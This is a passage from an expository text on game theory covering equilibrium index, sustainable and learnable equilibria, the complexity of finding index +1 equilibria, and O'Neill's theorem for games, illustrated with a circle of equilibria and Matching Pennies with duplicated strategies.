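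A game can have only isolated equilibria and still have no sustainable one. Govindan and colleagues describe a three-player game with exactly two equilibria, both isolated. At one of them, player 3 plays a pure strategy and the other two players each mix evenly between two strategies. When they use these strategies, each of the two gets 6 if they coordinate and 2 if they do not, so the equilibrium has index −1. The other equilibrium must have index +2, so neither is sustainable.

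To cover all games, Govindan and colleagues propose selecting whole components with positive index. Every game has at least one such component, because the indices of its components sum to +1. The segment in the Prisoner's Dilemma has positive index, and still does when further duplicate strategies are added.

### Is index +1 enough for a convention?

Some equilibria with index +1 look no more like conventions than the mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes. For example, two couples playing that game separately can be treated as playing one four-player game. If both couples play the mixed equilibrium, the Jacobian determinant is (−25) × (−25) = 625. With four unknown probabilities, the index has the same sign as the determinant, so it is +1. The combined profile is therefore sustainable, although neither couple's equilibrium is sustainable on its own.

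The strategies that make this profile unique must link the payoffs of the two couples, who otherwise play unrelated games. Mertens's Decomposition Axiom excludes this kind of dependence. In the 2023 version of their paper, Govindan and colleagues acknowledge that sustainable equilibria violate the axiom. They propose a stricter concept, strongly sustainable equilibria, which exist in every game whose equilibria are all regular.

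Hofbauer raised a different objection, concerning the three-option coordination game, in which both players always receive the same payoff. If neither player changes strategy in a direction that lowers their own payoff, this common payoff cannot fall. It is 10/3, or about 3.33, at the uniform mixture. If both players shift slightly, to probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it rises to 3.4, and they cannot then return to the uniform mixture. The equilibrium is therefore unstable under every adjustment process of this kind.

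Adding X, Y and Z makes the equilibrium unique but does not necessarily make it stable. Near the uniform mixture, the new columns are inferior replies. Under a process such as the replicator dynamics, in which strategies with above-average payoffs spread and unused strategies stay unused, play that starts without the new columns moves away from the equilibrium as it does in the original game.

Demichelis and Ritzberger's theorem requires a stable isolated equilibrium to have index +1, and it also covers components with more than one point. As McLennan explains, a stable component must have an index equal to its Euler characteristic, a number that describes its shape. The Euler characteristic is +1 for a point, a segment or any other convex set, and 0 for a circle. The segment in the entry game has index 0, so it cannot be stable. Hauk and Hurkens found a game in which every component is convex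 and none has index +1, so no component of that game is stable under any such process.

Govindan and colleagues accept that a positive index is not enough, and suggest combining it with another criterion. One candidate comes from Myerson and Weibull's *Tenable Strategy Blocks and Settled Equilibria* (2015), which studies blocks of conventional strategies that no player would want to leave when the others are likely to act conventionally and rationally. An equilibrium is settled if it uses only strategies from a block that contains no smaller block of this kind. In the coordination game, top and left already form such a block, so the uniform mixture, which uses all three options, is not settled.

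### Can players learn an equilibrium with index +1?

Another reply is that the instability depends on the players having exactly identical interests. Hofbauer called an equilibrium learnable if it is asymptotically stable under at least one myopic adjustment process, meaning that play that starts close to the equilibrium stays close and converges to it. A myopic adjustment process never moves in a direction that lowers expected payoffs, and it stops at every equilibrium. In 2003 Hofbauer announced that in generic two-player games the learnable equilibria are exactly those with index +1, but he never published a proof.

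*A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (Du, 2026) proves that index +1 implies learnability in generic symmetric two-player games. The conclusion fails in the three-option game even though all its equilibria are regular, so "generic" here excludes more than games with irregular equilibria. Du considers a version of the game that pays 2 for matching and 1 otherwise, and suggests that small payoff changes would make its uniform mixture learnable.

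The proof shows roughly what such learning would involve. Let z be the pair of amounts by which the first and second strategies out-earn the third. Du's process changes the probabilities of the first two strategies by αz plus β times z rotated by 90 degrees, where α is positive. The αz term raises the expected payoff, and the rotated term leaves it unchanged.

If the payoff from playing the first strategy against the second rises from 1 to 1 + ε, the linear equations for the process have trace 4α + βε and a positive determinant, so play converges to the nearby equilibrium exactly when the trace is negative. This is impossible if ε = 0. If ε = 0.01, β must be less than −400α, so only a tiny part of each adjustment would raise the players' payoffs. Learnability requires only that some permitted process converges, but this one seems an unlikely description of how people learn.

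### How hard is it to find an index +1 equilibrium?

The theorem identifies which isolated equilibria are sustainable, but finding one may take a very long time. In a nondegenerate two-player game, the sustainable equilibria are exactly those with index +1, so finding one is PPADS-complete by the result of Kontogiannis and colleagues. This means the problem is in the class PPADS and is as hard as any problem in it.

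A PPADS problem gives the start of one path in an enormous network and asks for a point where some path ends. A short program computes the points immediately before and after any given point, so following the known path would lead to a solution, but this could take exponentially many steps. PPAD problems also accept the start of another path as a solution. The corresponding result for PPAD, which concerns equilibria of any index, comes from Chen, Deng and Teng's *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007).

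The equilibrium problem belongs to PPADS because the Lemke–Howson paths, when directed from index −1 to index +1, end only at equilibria of index +1, and a computer can calculate each step quickly and exactly.

To prove that the problem is as hard as any in the class, Kontogiannis and colleagues convert an arbitrary network into a game. They draw the network as routes on a square grid and reconnect the routes wherever two cross, without creating or removing any ends. They then define a map from the square to itself with a fixed point of index +1 at each finish and one of index −1 at each start except the known one. Further steps turn the map into a two-player game and preserve these signs, so any equilibrium of index +1 can be used to find a finish in the original network.

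Earlier PPADS-complete problems took a circuit or a computer program as input, while this one takes only two payoff tables. It requires the promise that the game is nondegenerate, which is hard to check because deciding whether a two-player game is degenerate is NP-complete. Without the promise, the problem remains PPADS-complete if nonregular equilibria also count as answers.

An equilibrium known to be unique is not necessarily easy to find. In *The Complexity of Computing a Unique Nash Equilibrium* (2026), Ghosh, Goldberg and Hollender independently found a way to turn a network without isolated points into a game whose equilibria match one-to-one with the ends of the network's paths, excluding the known start. If the known path is the only one with ends, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and finding it is as hard as finding that path's other end.

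Finding the equilibrium at the end of a particular Lemke–Howson path is harder still, as far as anyone knows. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved in 2013 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

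## A game with a circle of equilibria: picking out one point by a small payoff change

Adding inferior replies can make an equilibrium unique only if it is isolated. Kohlberg and Mertens's 1986 paper contains a game with no isolated equilibria, because its equilibria form a closed loop. After adding at most one duplicate strategy, a tiny payoff change can still make any chosen point on the loop the only equilibrium.

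| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| b | 1, −1 | −2, −2 | 0, −1 |
| m | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

### The six segments

Suppose player 2 plays L with probability λ and R with probability ρ. Player 1 then earns λ − ρ from t, −λ − ρ from m and λ − 2ρ from b. Since t earns 2λ more than m and ρ more than b, t is always a best reply. Strategy m is a best reply only if player 2 never plays L, and b only if player 2 never plays R.

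The game stays the same if we swap the players and also swap t with L, m with M, and b with R. So L is always a best reply for player 2, M is a best reply only if player 1 never plays t, and R is a best reply only if player 1 never plays b.

A profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the players do not use both strategies of any of the pairs (m, L), (b, R) and (t, M). If player 1 used all three rows, player 2 would have no column left. That leaves six segments of equilibria:

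- t against any mixture of L and R;
- any mixture of t and m against R;
- m against any mixture of R and M;
- any mixture of m and b against M;
- b against any mixture of M and L;
- any mixture of b and t against L.

Joined end to end, the segments of equilibria form a hexagon with corners (t, L), (t, R), (m, R), (m, M), (b, M) and (b, L), which is topologically a circle. Payoffs vary around the hexagon. Both players get 1 at (t, L) and 0 at (m, M), while at (t, R) player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 1.

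The circle is the game's only component, so its index is +1. It is therefore payoff-robust and hyperstable as a whole.

### Making one profile the only equilibrium

No small payoff change in the original three-by-three game can make its only equilibrium the profile in which player 1 mixes t and b equally and player 2 plays L. Against the even mixture, L gives player 2 a payoff 1 higher than M and 1/2 higher than R, so L remains player 2's only best reply after a small change. Player 1 is then willing to mix only if t and b give equal payoffs against L, and in that case nearby mixtures of t and b are also equilibria when player 2 plays L.

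In *O'Neill's Theorem for Games*, Govindan and colleagues solve this problem by adding a duplicate L′ of L and changing some payoffs by ε.

| | L | L′ | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 + ε, 1 | 1, 1 + ε | −1 + ε, 1 | ε, −1 |
| b | 1, −1 + ε | 1 + ε, −1 | −2, −2 | 0, −1 |
| m | −1, 0 | −1, ε | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The strategies m, R and M are now strictly dominated. Player 1 earns more from t than from m in every column, and player 2 earns more from L′ than from R in every row. Neither L nor L′ strictly dominates M on its own, since L ties with M against m, and L′ ties with M against b. But an even mixture of L and L′ does, because its payoffs to player 2 against t, m and b are 1 + ε/2, ε/2 and −1 + ε/2, compared with −1, 0 and −1 from M.

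The remaining game has rows t and b and columns L and L′. Player 1 prefers t against L and b against L′, while Player 2 prefers L′ against t and L against b, each by ε. The incentives match those in Matching Pennies, so the only equilibrium has both players mixing evenly. Since L′ is a duplicate of L, this equilibrium is exactly equivalent to the chosen profile, however small ε is.

The equilibrium is also regular. The Jacobian of the two indifference equations has rows (0, 2ε) and (−2ε, 0) and determinant 4ε², which confirms that the index is +1. The game therefore still has a single equilibrium after any further payoff changes that are small enough relative to ε.

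Unequal bonuses select other mixtures of t and b. To make player 1 play t with probability p, we can give player 2 a bonus of (1 − p)ε for L′ against t and pε for L against b, leaving the other payoffs in the table unchanged. Player 2 is then indifferent between L and L′ exactly when player 1 plays t with probability p.

Selecting a corner requires no duplicate. Giving player 1 a bonus of ε for t and player 2 a bonus of ε for L makes both strategies strictly dominant, so only (t, L) remains. Even (m, M), where both players use weakly dominated strategies and get 0, can become the only equilibrium. Suppose player 2's payoff falls by ε for R and rises by ε for M in every row, while player 1's payoff rises by ε for b and by 2ε for m in every column. L now strictly dominates R. Without R, b strictly dominates t, and without t, M strictly dominates L. Player 1's best reply to M is then m, which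 gives 2ε, while b gives ε. Similar changes, with at most one duplicate, can single out every other point of the circle.

### Giving the same profile index −1

Govindan and colleagues then swap two pairs of player 2's payoffs. Against t, the bonus now goes to L instead of L′, and against b it goes to L′ instead of L. Everything else stays the same. Strategy t still strictly dominates m, L′ strictly dominates M, and an even mixture of L and L′ strictly dominates R. The remaining game is:

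| | L | L′ |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1 + ε, 1 + ε | 1, 1 |
| b | 1, −1 | 1 + ε, −1 + ε |

Both players now prefer to pair t with L and b with L′, as in Battle of the Sexes. The game has two strict equilibria, (t, L) and (b, L′), each with index +1, and a mixed equilibrium with index −1 in which both players mix evenly. In the original game, these equilibria are equivalent to (t, L), (b, L) and an even mixture of t and b against L, respectively.

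The mixed profile thus has index +1 after one arbitrarily small change and −1 after another. Its index depends on the incentives that the bonuses create. The original game determines only the sum of the indices around the circle, which is +1 in both cases.

### O'Neill's theorem for continuous maps

Barrett O'Neill proved the corresponding result for fixed points of continuous maps in 1953. Let C be a component of the fixed points of a continuous map f, with a Euclidean neighbourhood, meaning that there is room to move in every direction around C. For any distinct points x₁, …, xₖ in C and any integers r₁, …, rₖ that add up to the index of C, there are maps arbitrarily close to f whose only fixed points near C are x₁, …, xₖ, with indices r₁, …, rₖ.

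McLennan's *Selected Topics in the Theory of Fixed Points* (1988) gives a simple one-dimensional example of how a small change selects a single point. Let f send every number below 1/3 to 1/3, every number above 2/3 to 2/3, and every number in between to itself. The fixed points form the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. For any point x* in this interval and a small positive η, the map f(x) + η(x* − x) has x* as its only fixed point, because the extra term moves every other point of the interval towards x*.

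The full theorem fails in one dimension, though. On a line, the graph of a map must cross the diagonal in alternating directions, so the nonzero indices of successive fixed points alternate between +1 and −1. Three fixed points in an interval could not, for example, have indices +1, +1 and −1 from left to right. This restriction disappears in two or more dimensions because there is room to go around a fixed point. McLennan proves a version for two or more dimensions in which each chosen index is +1 or −1, and Govindan and Pahl (2024) give one for piecewise linear approximations in *O'Neill's theorem for PL approximations*.

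A set of fixed points of a map f is essential if every map sufficiently close to f has a fixed point near the set. McLennan shows that if the fixed points of a map on a compact convex set are connected and have nonzero index, the only minimal essential set is the whole set of fixed points. If the index is zero, even the whole set is inessential. Essential sets therefore select entire components, and the index already identifies which ones. McLennan suggests that this is why mathematicians later paid little attention to essential sets.

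According to McLennan, this mathematics was largely complete before Reinhard Selten began the study of robust equilibria in game theory in 1975. After reading the first version of Kohlberg and Mertens's paper, Andreu Mas-Colell rediscovered methods that Kinoshita had published in 1952, and no one noticed the earlier work for more than a year.

### The theorem for games

Payoff changes are more limited than changes to maps, so O'Neill's theorem does not apply directly to games. Govindan and Wilson showed that duplicate strategies make payoff changes flexible enough to remove all equilibria near any component of index 0. Govindan and colleagues later extended this result to components of every index.

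Let G be a finite game whose components C₁, …, Cₖ have indices c₁, …, cₖ. For every ε > 0, there are disjoint neighbourhoods V₁, …, Vₖ of the components for which the following is true. Choose any finite set of distinct completely mixed profiles inside these neighbourhoods, and give each profile a sign, +1 or −1, so that the signs in each Vᵢ add up to cᵢ. Then there is a game equivalent to G, and a change of its payoffs by at most ε, after which:

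- the game has exactly one equilibrium equivalent to each chosen profile, and no others;
- the index of each equilibrium is the sign chosen for it.

The neighbourhoods depend on ε but not on the chosen profiles, while the duplicates and the payoff change may depend on both. In the circle game, we can choose one profile with sign +1, two with +1 and one with −1, or any larger set with one more +1 than −1. Near a component of index 0, such as the segment in the entry game, we can choose no profiles, which gives Govindan and Wilson's result. A component of index 2 requires at least two profiles.

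The profiles must lie near a component, since small payoff changes create equilibria only near the original ones. But they need not be equilibria of the original game, and in the circle game they never are, because every equilibrium on the circle leaves some strategies unused and so is not completely mixed. The theorem therefore gives only approximations to the even mixture of t and b against L, whereas the explicit bonuses above select it exactly. In one approximation, player 1 plays t, m and b with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and player 2 plays L, M and R with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

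This example also shows why the duplicates may have to copy mixed strategies. Against player 1's mixture, M gives player 2 a payoff 0.98 lower than L does, so no small bonus could make player 2 willing to play M. But player 2's mixture earns only about 0.015 less than L, because it rarely uses M or R. If a new pure strategy copies this mixture, a small bonus is enough to make the copy a best reply.

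The boundary also complicates the proof. O'Neill's method changes the direction in which a map moves nearby points. If a component lies on the boundary of the strategy space, some of the new directions may point out of the space, where probabilities would be negative. Govindan and colleagues avoid this by first replacing the best replies with a nearby continuous map whose fixed points are all completely mixed.

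The game version also allows only the indices +1 and −1, while O'Neill's theorem allows any integers. A nearby map can replace a component of index 2 with a single fixed point of index 2, but the theorem for games does not establish whether a payoff change can do the same. Pahl showed that individual equilibria with such indices exist in three-player games.

### Payoff-robustness cannot rank the points of a component

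Robustness to small payoff changes does not single out a point of the circle. For any point, an arbitrarily small payoff change in an equivalent game can leave only one equilibrium, far from that point. The same is true of any closed part of the circle that omits at least one point, because we can place the only equilibrium near an omitted point. Only the whole circle has an equilibrium nearby after every such change.

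The theorem extends this conclusion to every component with nonzero index and distinguishes positive from negative indices. Govindan and colleagues consider generic payoff changes, after which every equilibrium has index +1 or −1. If a component has positive index, every sufficiently small generic change in any equivalent game produces at least one equilibrium of index +1 near the component, because the indices there add up to a positive number. The components with positive index are exactly the minimal sets with this property. If we removed part of such a component, we could choose a change that puts all the new equilibria near the missing part. Near a component with negative index, we can choose a change that produces only equilibria of index −1.

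A less demanding test assumes that players sometimes make mistakes, so every pure strategy always has at least a tiny probability. Since L and R both have positive probability, t is strictly better than m and b. For the same reason, L is strictly better than M and R. The players therefore stay close to (t, L), whatever mistakes they make. Selten's perfect equilibrium and Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets both use tests of this kind, and in this game both select only (t, L).

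Mistakes in play are equivalent to certain small payoff changes, because a player who intends to play t but occasionally plays m gets a slightly different expected payoff. In the circle game, all such changes favour (t, L). Payoff-robustness also considers changes that mistakes could not produce, including the one that left only (m, M). Whether it is reasonable to require payoff-robustness therefore depends on how much players and analysts might be wrong about the payoffs.

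### Players who ignore small gains

A bonus of ε can affect the outcome only if players respond to gains of that size. Even without bonuses, the circle game is a hard case for theories of how players reach equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, used it to prove that no rule of a certain kind for adjusting strategies converges to equilibrium in every game. Under rules of this kind, strategies change continuously and without randomness, and players at an equilibrium stay there. Convergence here means that some continuous quantity falls along every path outside the equilibrium set and is constant on each component of that set.

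The proof is by contradiction. If such a rule converged, it would eventually move a disc of profiles whose edge is the circle into a thin tube around the circle. The edge would stay fixed because it consists of equilibria, so the disc would still span the circle while lying inside the tube. This is impossible because the hole in the middle of the circle lies outside the tube.

This definition of convergence requires more than for every path to end at an equilibrium. A rule that moved players across the disc from one side of the circle to the other could make every path end at an equilibrium, but it would not meet the definition. The falling quantity would have to be lower at the end of a path than at its start, yet it must be the same all around the circle.

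Once the payoff change leaves only one equilibrium, a convergent rule does exist. Milionis and colleagues construct one in which players move straight towards a chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total amount they could gain by switching to best replies. The rule requires players to know where the equilibrium is and to respond to gains that may be as small as ε.

If players instead stay put whenever nobody can gain more than some fixed small amount, the impossibility returns. Milionis and colleagues prove that for a set of games with positive measure, including slightly changed versions of the circle game, no such rule converges even to the set of approximate equilibria.

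## Matching Pennies with duplicated strategies: choosing one of many equivalent profiles

The equilibria of the circle game differ in how the players behave and what they earn. Duplicate strategies can also produce a continuum of equivalent equilibria, and a small payoff change can single out one of these too. Matching Pennies with duplicated strategies is a simple example. Without the duplicates, the game has only one equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

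In this version of Matching Pennies, each player has two copies of heads, H₁ and H₂, and one tails strategy, T. Player 1 still wins 1 from player 2 if both show heads, whichever copies they use, or both show tails, and loses 1 otherwise. In equilibrium each player must still show heads with probability 1/2, but can divide that probability between the two copies in any way. Each player's probability of H₁ can therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2, independently of the other's, so the isolated equilibrium becomes a square of equivalent equilibria, with index +1.

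### A smaller game between the copies

Choose a number λ between 0 and 1, and let v₁ = 1 − λ and v₂ = −λ. When player 1 plays Hᵢ and player 2 plays Hⱼ, add εvᵢvⱼ to player 1's payoff and subtract it from player 2's. The table shows player 1's payoffs, and player 2's are the negatives of these.

| | H₁ | H₂ | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 1 + ε(1 − λ)² | 1 − ελ(1 − λ) | −1 |
| H₂ | 1 − ελ(1 − λ) | 1 + ελ² | −1 |
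| T | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No payoff changes by more than ε. When both players show heads, player 1 does slightly better if they use the same copy of heads, and player 2 does slightly better if they use different copies. The copies therefore form a second game of Matching Pennies inside the first, with much smaller stakes.

In the only equilibrium of the new game, each player chooses H₁ with probability λ/2, H₂ with probability (1 − λ)/2 and T with probability 1/2. With λ = 0.3, for example, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5.

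To see that this is an equilibrium, let y₁ and y₂ be player 2's probabilities of H₁ and H₂, let h be their sum, and let b = (1 − λ)y₁ − λy₂. Player 1 earns 2h − 1 + εvᵢb from Hᵢ and 1 − 2h from T. At the stated probabilities, h = 1/2 and b = 0, so player 1 earns 0 from all three strategies and is willing to mix. The same calculation applies to player 2.

To see that there is no other, call this equilibrium (x\*, y\*), and let (x, y) be any equilibrium of the new game. Write u for player 1's expected payoff, which player 2 wants to make as low as possible. Then

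u(x\*, y\*) ≥ u(x, y\*) ≥ u(x, y) ≥ u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*).

The first and third inequalities hold because player 1 cannot gain by leaving an equilibrium, and the second and fourth because player 2 cannot. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Therefore x\* earns player 1 as much against y as x does, so x\* is a best reply to y. Since x\* uses all three strategies, each of them is also a best reply to y.

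This determines y. H₁ earns εb more than H₂, so b = 0. Heads and tails then earn the same only if 2h − 1 = 1 − 2h, so h = 1/2. The equations y₁ + y₂ = 1/2 and (1 − λ)y₁ = λy₂ have one solution, y₁ = λ/2 and y₂ = (1 − λ)/2. The same argument with the players' roles exchanged gives x = x\*. The argument works for every positive ε, so ε needs to be small only to keep the new payoffs close to the old ones.

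The players can also split heads between H₁ and H₂ in different proportions. Let w₁ = 1 − μ and w₂ = −μ for another number μ between 0 and 1. If we replace εvᵢvⱼ with εvᵢwⱼ, player 1 plays H₁ with probability λ/2 and player 2 plays it with probability μ/2. By varying λ and μ, we can select any point in the interior of the square.

The Jacobian of the four indifference equations has determinant 16ε², so the selected equilibrium is regular. The game therefore still has a single equilibrium after further payoff changes that are small enough relative to ε.

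### Corners and edges of the square

The formula does not work for λ = 1, where it changes only the payoffs at (H₂, H₂). Player 2 then avoids H₂, but player 1 can still divide the probability of heads between H₁ and H₂ in any way, so a segment of equilibria remains. To select the corner where both players use only H₁, we can subtract ε from each player's payoff from H₂. H₁ then strictly dominates H₂, and the remaining strategies form ordinary Matching Pennies.

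The other points on the edges are harder to select. If player 1 uses both copies of heads and player 2 uses only H₁, then player 1 uses three strategies and player 2 uses two. A unique equilibrium of a two-player game is always regular, and at a regular equilibrium both players use the same number of strategies. So no payoff change, large or small, can make such a profile the only equilibrium.

Adding another duplicate solves the problem. We give player 2 two copies of tails, T₁ and T₂, and subtract ε from player 2's payoff from H₂, so that player 2 never uses it. We then apply the changes εvᵢwⱼ when player 1 plays Hᵢ and player 2 plays Tⱼ. Both players now use three strategies, and by the proof above there is again only one equilibrium. The same remedy solved the same problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma with one duplicate.

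### Splitting a regular equilibrium into three

A different payoff change with the same duplicates turns the original equilibrium into three. Adding εvᵢvⱼ to both players' payoffs when one plays Hᵢ and the other plays Hⱼ makes both prefer to use the same copy. The profile with probabilities λ/2, (1 − λ)/2 and 1/2 is still an equilibrium, but there are now two others, one in which both players use only H₁ and T and one in which both use only H₂ and T. At each of these two, the unused copy is an inferior reply. Deleting it leaves a two-by-two game with a single equilibrium, so each has index +1. Because the three indices must sum to +1, the first profile now has index −1.

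With λ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the three equilibria have the following probabilities of heads:

| Copies in use | Player 1 | Player 2 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ only | 0.506 | 0.494 | +1 |
| H₂ only | 0.501 | 0.499 | +1 |
| Both | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1 |

Replacing the copies with heads turns these equilibria into three different profiles of the original game.

No small payoff change in the original two-by-two game could do this, because its equilibrium is regular. With two copies of heads, player 1's incentives depend on both how often player 2 shows heads and which copy player 2 uses, which allows several equilibria close together.

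The theorem for games needs duplicates because of this extra freedom. As Govindan and colleagues point out, a map close to the Nash map of a game need not be the Nash map of any game with slightly different payoffs. Their proof first finds a map with the required fixed points, then adds enough duplicates for a payoff table to reproduce the map's behaviour. Ordinary Matching Pennies, with one heads strategy, can illustrate each stage. Each player's strategy is then just the probability of heads, so the profiles form a square.

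### Replacing best replies with a continuous function

In Matching Pennies, player 1's best reply jumps from tails to heads as player 2's probability of heads rises past 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every mixture is a best reply. The proof requires a continuous function, so it replaces the jump with something like a steep ramp, along which player 1's probability of heads rises from 0 to 1.

Replies on the ramp earn slightly less than the best reply. If the ramp has slope K and player 2's probability of heads is 1/2 + t, player 1 plays heads with probability 1/2 + Kt instead of 1. This lowers player 1's payoff by (1/2 − Kt) × 4t, which is at most 1/(4K). A slope above 1/(4ε) therefore keeps every reply within ε of the best payoff. With ε = 0.01, any slope above 25 is enough.

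The same can be done in any finite game. There is a continuous function f that maps each profile σ to a profile f(σ) in which every player's strategy earns within ε of the best payoff against σ. Govindan and colleagues use best replies instead of Nash's 1951 map because the gap between a strategy's payoff and the best payoff determines how large a bonus would make f(σ) optimal. They also mix f with a small amount of a completely mixed profile, which keeps the fixed points away from the boundary.

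### Moving the fixed points

The next task is to change f so that its fixed points are exactly the chosen profiles. Near a component, each player's current strategy is within ε of a best reply, so shortening the step from σ to f(σ) there, or changing its direction, still leaves each player within ε of the best payoff.

As in the proof about sustainable equilibria, we can picture f as arrows that have length zero only at fixed points. In Matching Pennies the arrows lie in a plane, and as we go once anticlockwise around the equilibrium, the arrows also turn anticlockwise once. The index is the number of anticlockwise turns, counting each clockwise turn as −1.

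The proof constructs the arrows near each chosen profile explicitly. Around each player's chosen probability, f stretches a short interval over a longer one with the same centre, which is the only fixed point. In one dimension, stretching alone gives index −1, while stretching and reversing the interval gives +1. When each player's part of the map depends only on that player's strategy, the indices of the parts multiply. To get the chosen index, we can therefore always reverse player 2's interval, and reverse player 1's only if the chosen index is +1. Players with more than two strategies have triangles, tetrahedra or higher-dimensional simplices instead of intervals.

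The arrows are now fixed near each chosen profile and on the outer edge of a neighbourhood of the component. The region in between must still be filled with arrows of nonzero length. By the Hopf Extension Theorem, this is possible if the number of turns around the outer edge equals the sum of the turns around the chosen profiles. The first number is the component's index and the second is the sum of the chosen indices, so they are equal by the hypothesis of the theorem for games.

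The reason is easiest to see with one chosen profile, where the region between the profile and the outer edge is a ring. If the arrows make the same number of turns along both edges of the ring, we can continuously deform one edge's pattern of directions into the other's and fill the ring with the intermediate patterns. If the numbers differ, no such deformation exists, and at least one arrow in the ring must have length zero.

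In higher dimensions, the possible directions form a sphere instead of a circle, and the degree replaces the number of turns. The degree counts how many times the directions along the boundary cover the sphere, with a sign for orientation. The removed regions count with the opposite sign because their edges face inwards, so the condition is that the total degree along the whole boundary is zero.

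### Turning points of the strategy set into pure strategies

The new function f has the right fixed points, but its values are completely mixed, and a mixed strategy is a best reply only if every pure strategy it uses is also a best reply. If payoffs in the original game made f(σ) a best reply at every profile σ, then every pure strategy would be a best reply at every profile, and every profile would be an equilibrium.

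To avoid this, Govindan and colleagues triangulate each player's strategy set, which means dividing it into simplices, any two of which meet in a common face or not at all. Each vertex then becomes a new pure strategy that duplicates the mixed strategy at that point.

In Matching Pennies, a triangulation cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into shorter ones. Cuts at every multiple of 0.1 give each player eleven pure strategies: tails, heads and nine copies of mixtures. Suppose f assigns player 1 a 0.63 probability of heads. Player 1 can produce this by choosing the copy of 0.6 with probability 0.7 and the copy of 0.7 with probability 0.3. Only these two strategies need to be best replies, and the other nine can be inferior.

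A player whose current probability of heads is 0.42 would represent it by mixing the copies of 0.4 and 0.5. If only the copies of 0.6 and 0.7 can be best replies, the player is using copies that are not best replies, so the current profile is not an equilibrium. The proof makes the triangulation fine enough that this happens to some player at every profile outside the small simplices around the chosen profiles.

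Duplicates also help when two chosen profiles give a player the same mixed strategy, which would otherwise make their small simplices overlap. If necessary, Govindan and colleagues first duplicate every pure strategy so that they can represent the mixture with different copies in each profile.

### Copying the next player's strategy

Player 1's best reply depends only on the other players' strategies, but player 1's part of f may depend on player 1's own strategy. This mismatch is worst near the chosen profiles, where the stretching of each player's interval depends only on that player's own strategy.

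The solution is the same as in the proof about sustainable equilibria. Each player also chooses a copy of the next player's strategy, and the last player copies the first player's. These copies do not affect the original payoffs, so strategies that differ only in the copy are duplicates. Govindan and Wilson used the same device in their earlier proof for components of index 0.

With two players, player 2 keeps a copy of player 1's strategy. Player 1's part of the new map uses this copy in place of player 1's actual strategy, and player 2's part updates the copy to match the actual strategy. Each player's part of the map now depends only on the other player's choices. At a fixed point the copy is accurate, so the fixed points are the same as before.

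The indices are the same too. To show this, Govindan and colleagues gradually replace each player's own strategy with the other player's copy of it in the map. No fixed point leaves or enters the small regions around the chosen profiles during this change, so the profiles' indices stay constant.

### Bonuses that depend on the profile

The proof now gives each new pure strategy a two-part bonus at every profile, which makes each player want to follow the map.

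The first part gives bonuses to the strategies close to the one that f assigns to the player, raising their payoffs to a common level at or slightly above the best payoff available in the original game. These strategies already earn within ε of the best payoff, so the bonuses can be smaller than ε.

The second part is a tiny number ε₀ multiplied by the strategy's probability in the mixture representing f(σ). If f assigns player 1 a 0.63 probability of heads, the copy of 0.6 gets 0.7ε₀, the copy of 0.7 gets 0.3ε₀, and all other strategies get nothing from this part. The copy of 0.6 is the only best reply because it has the largest bonus.

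At a chosen profile, by contrast, several strategies tie because the proof places each chosen strategy at the centre of its simplex. All the vertices then have equal weight and receive the same bonus, so the player is willing to mix evenly over them, which produces the chosen strategy.

The copies of other players' strategies also need bonuses. A player who chooses a vertex as a copy gets ε₀ times the weight that the next player's actual strategy gives to that vertex. This makes it optimal to copy only vertices of the simplex containing that strategy.

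Govindan and colleagues prove that the chosen profiles are exactly those that are best replies to themselves when the players receive the bonuses assigned to that profile, and that they have the chosen indices. They take weighted averages of the map and the new best-reply correspondence, and show that no other fixed points appear at any weight.

### Putting the bonuses into a payoff table

These bonuses do not yet define a finite game, because expected payoffs in a finite game are linear in each player's probabilities, and the bonuses need not be.

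The proof therefore triangulates the enlarged strategy sets again, finely enough that the bonuses hardly change within any small simplex. The new vertices become further duplicates, and the payoff table includes the right bonus for each combination of vertices. If every player mixes only over the vertices of one small simplex, the expected bonus is an average of nearly equal numbers, so it is close to the intended bonus.

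But players could also mix over vertices that are far apart. A player can produce a 0.5 probability of heads by choosing a copy of 0.5, by mixing evenly over copies of 0.25 and 0.75, or by mixing evenly over tails and heads. These strategies have the same original payoffs, but the last would give the other player the average of the bonuses intended for 0 and 1, which may be very different from the bonus intended for 0.5.

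A small penalty prevents this. It is a convex function that is linear on each piece of the triangulation and bends where the pieces meet. On an interval, we can use the sum of the distances to the cut points. With cuts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the three ways of playing 0.5 have these penalties:

| Strategies used | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 alone | 0.50 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 equally | 0.75 |
| 0 and 1 equally | 1.50 |

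Multiplying the penalty by a small number α keeps the payoff change small and preserves this order. The player's other payoffs are the same for all three, so even a tiny penalty determines which is best. In general, the way to produce a mixture with the smallest penalty uses only vertices of the simplex that contains it.

Govindan and Wilson give a compact version of this construction for symmetric equilibria of symmetric two-player games. Let G be the original table of the row player's payoffs. Let each column of A be the mixed strategy that one of the new pure strategies copies, and let the corresponding column of B list the bonuses intended for that mixed strategy. The new payoff table is

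AᵀGA + AᵀB,

with αγ(p) subtracted throughout the row for strategy p, where γ is the convex penalty. If the opponent's mixture σ uses only vertices of one piece of the triangulation, and the bonus function g is linear on that piece, then Bσ = g(Aσ). The payoff table then produces exactly the bonus intended for the mixed strategy Aσ.

### Leaving one representative

At this stage every equilibrium of the new game is equivalent to a chosen profile, but each chosen profile may still have infinitely many equivalent equilibria. This is because a pure strategy now pairs a vertex from the player's own strategy set with a vertex copied from the next player's set. The payoffs and bonuses depend on how often a player uses each vertex from either set, but not on how the player pairs them.

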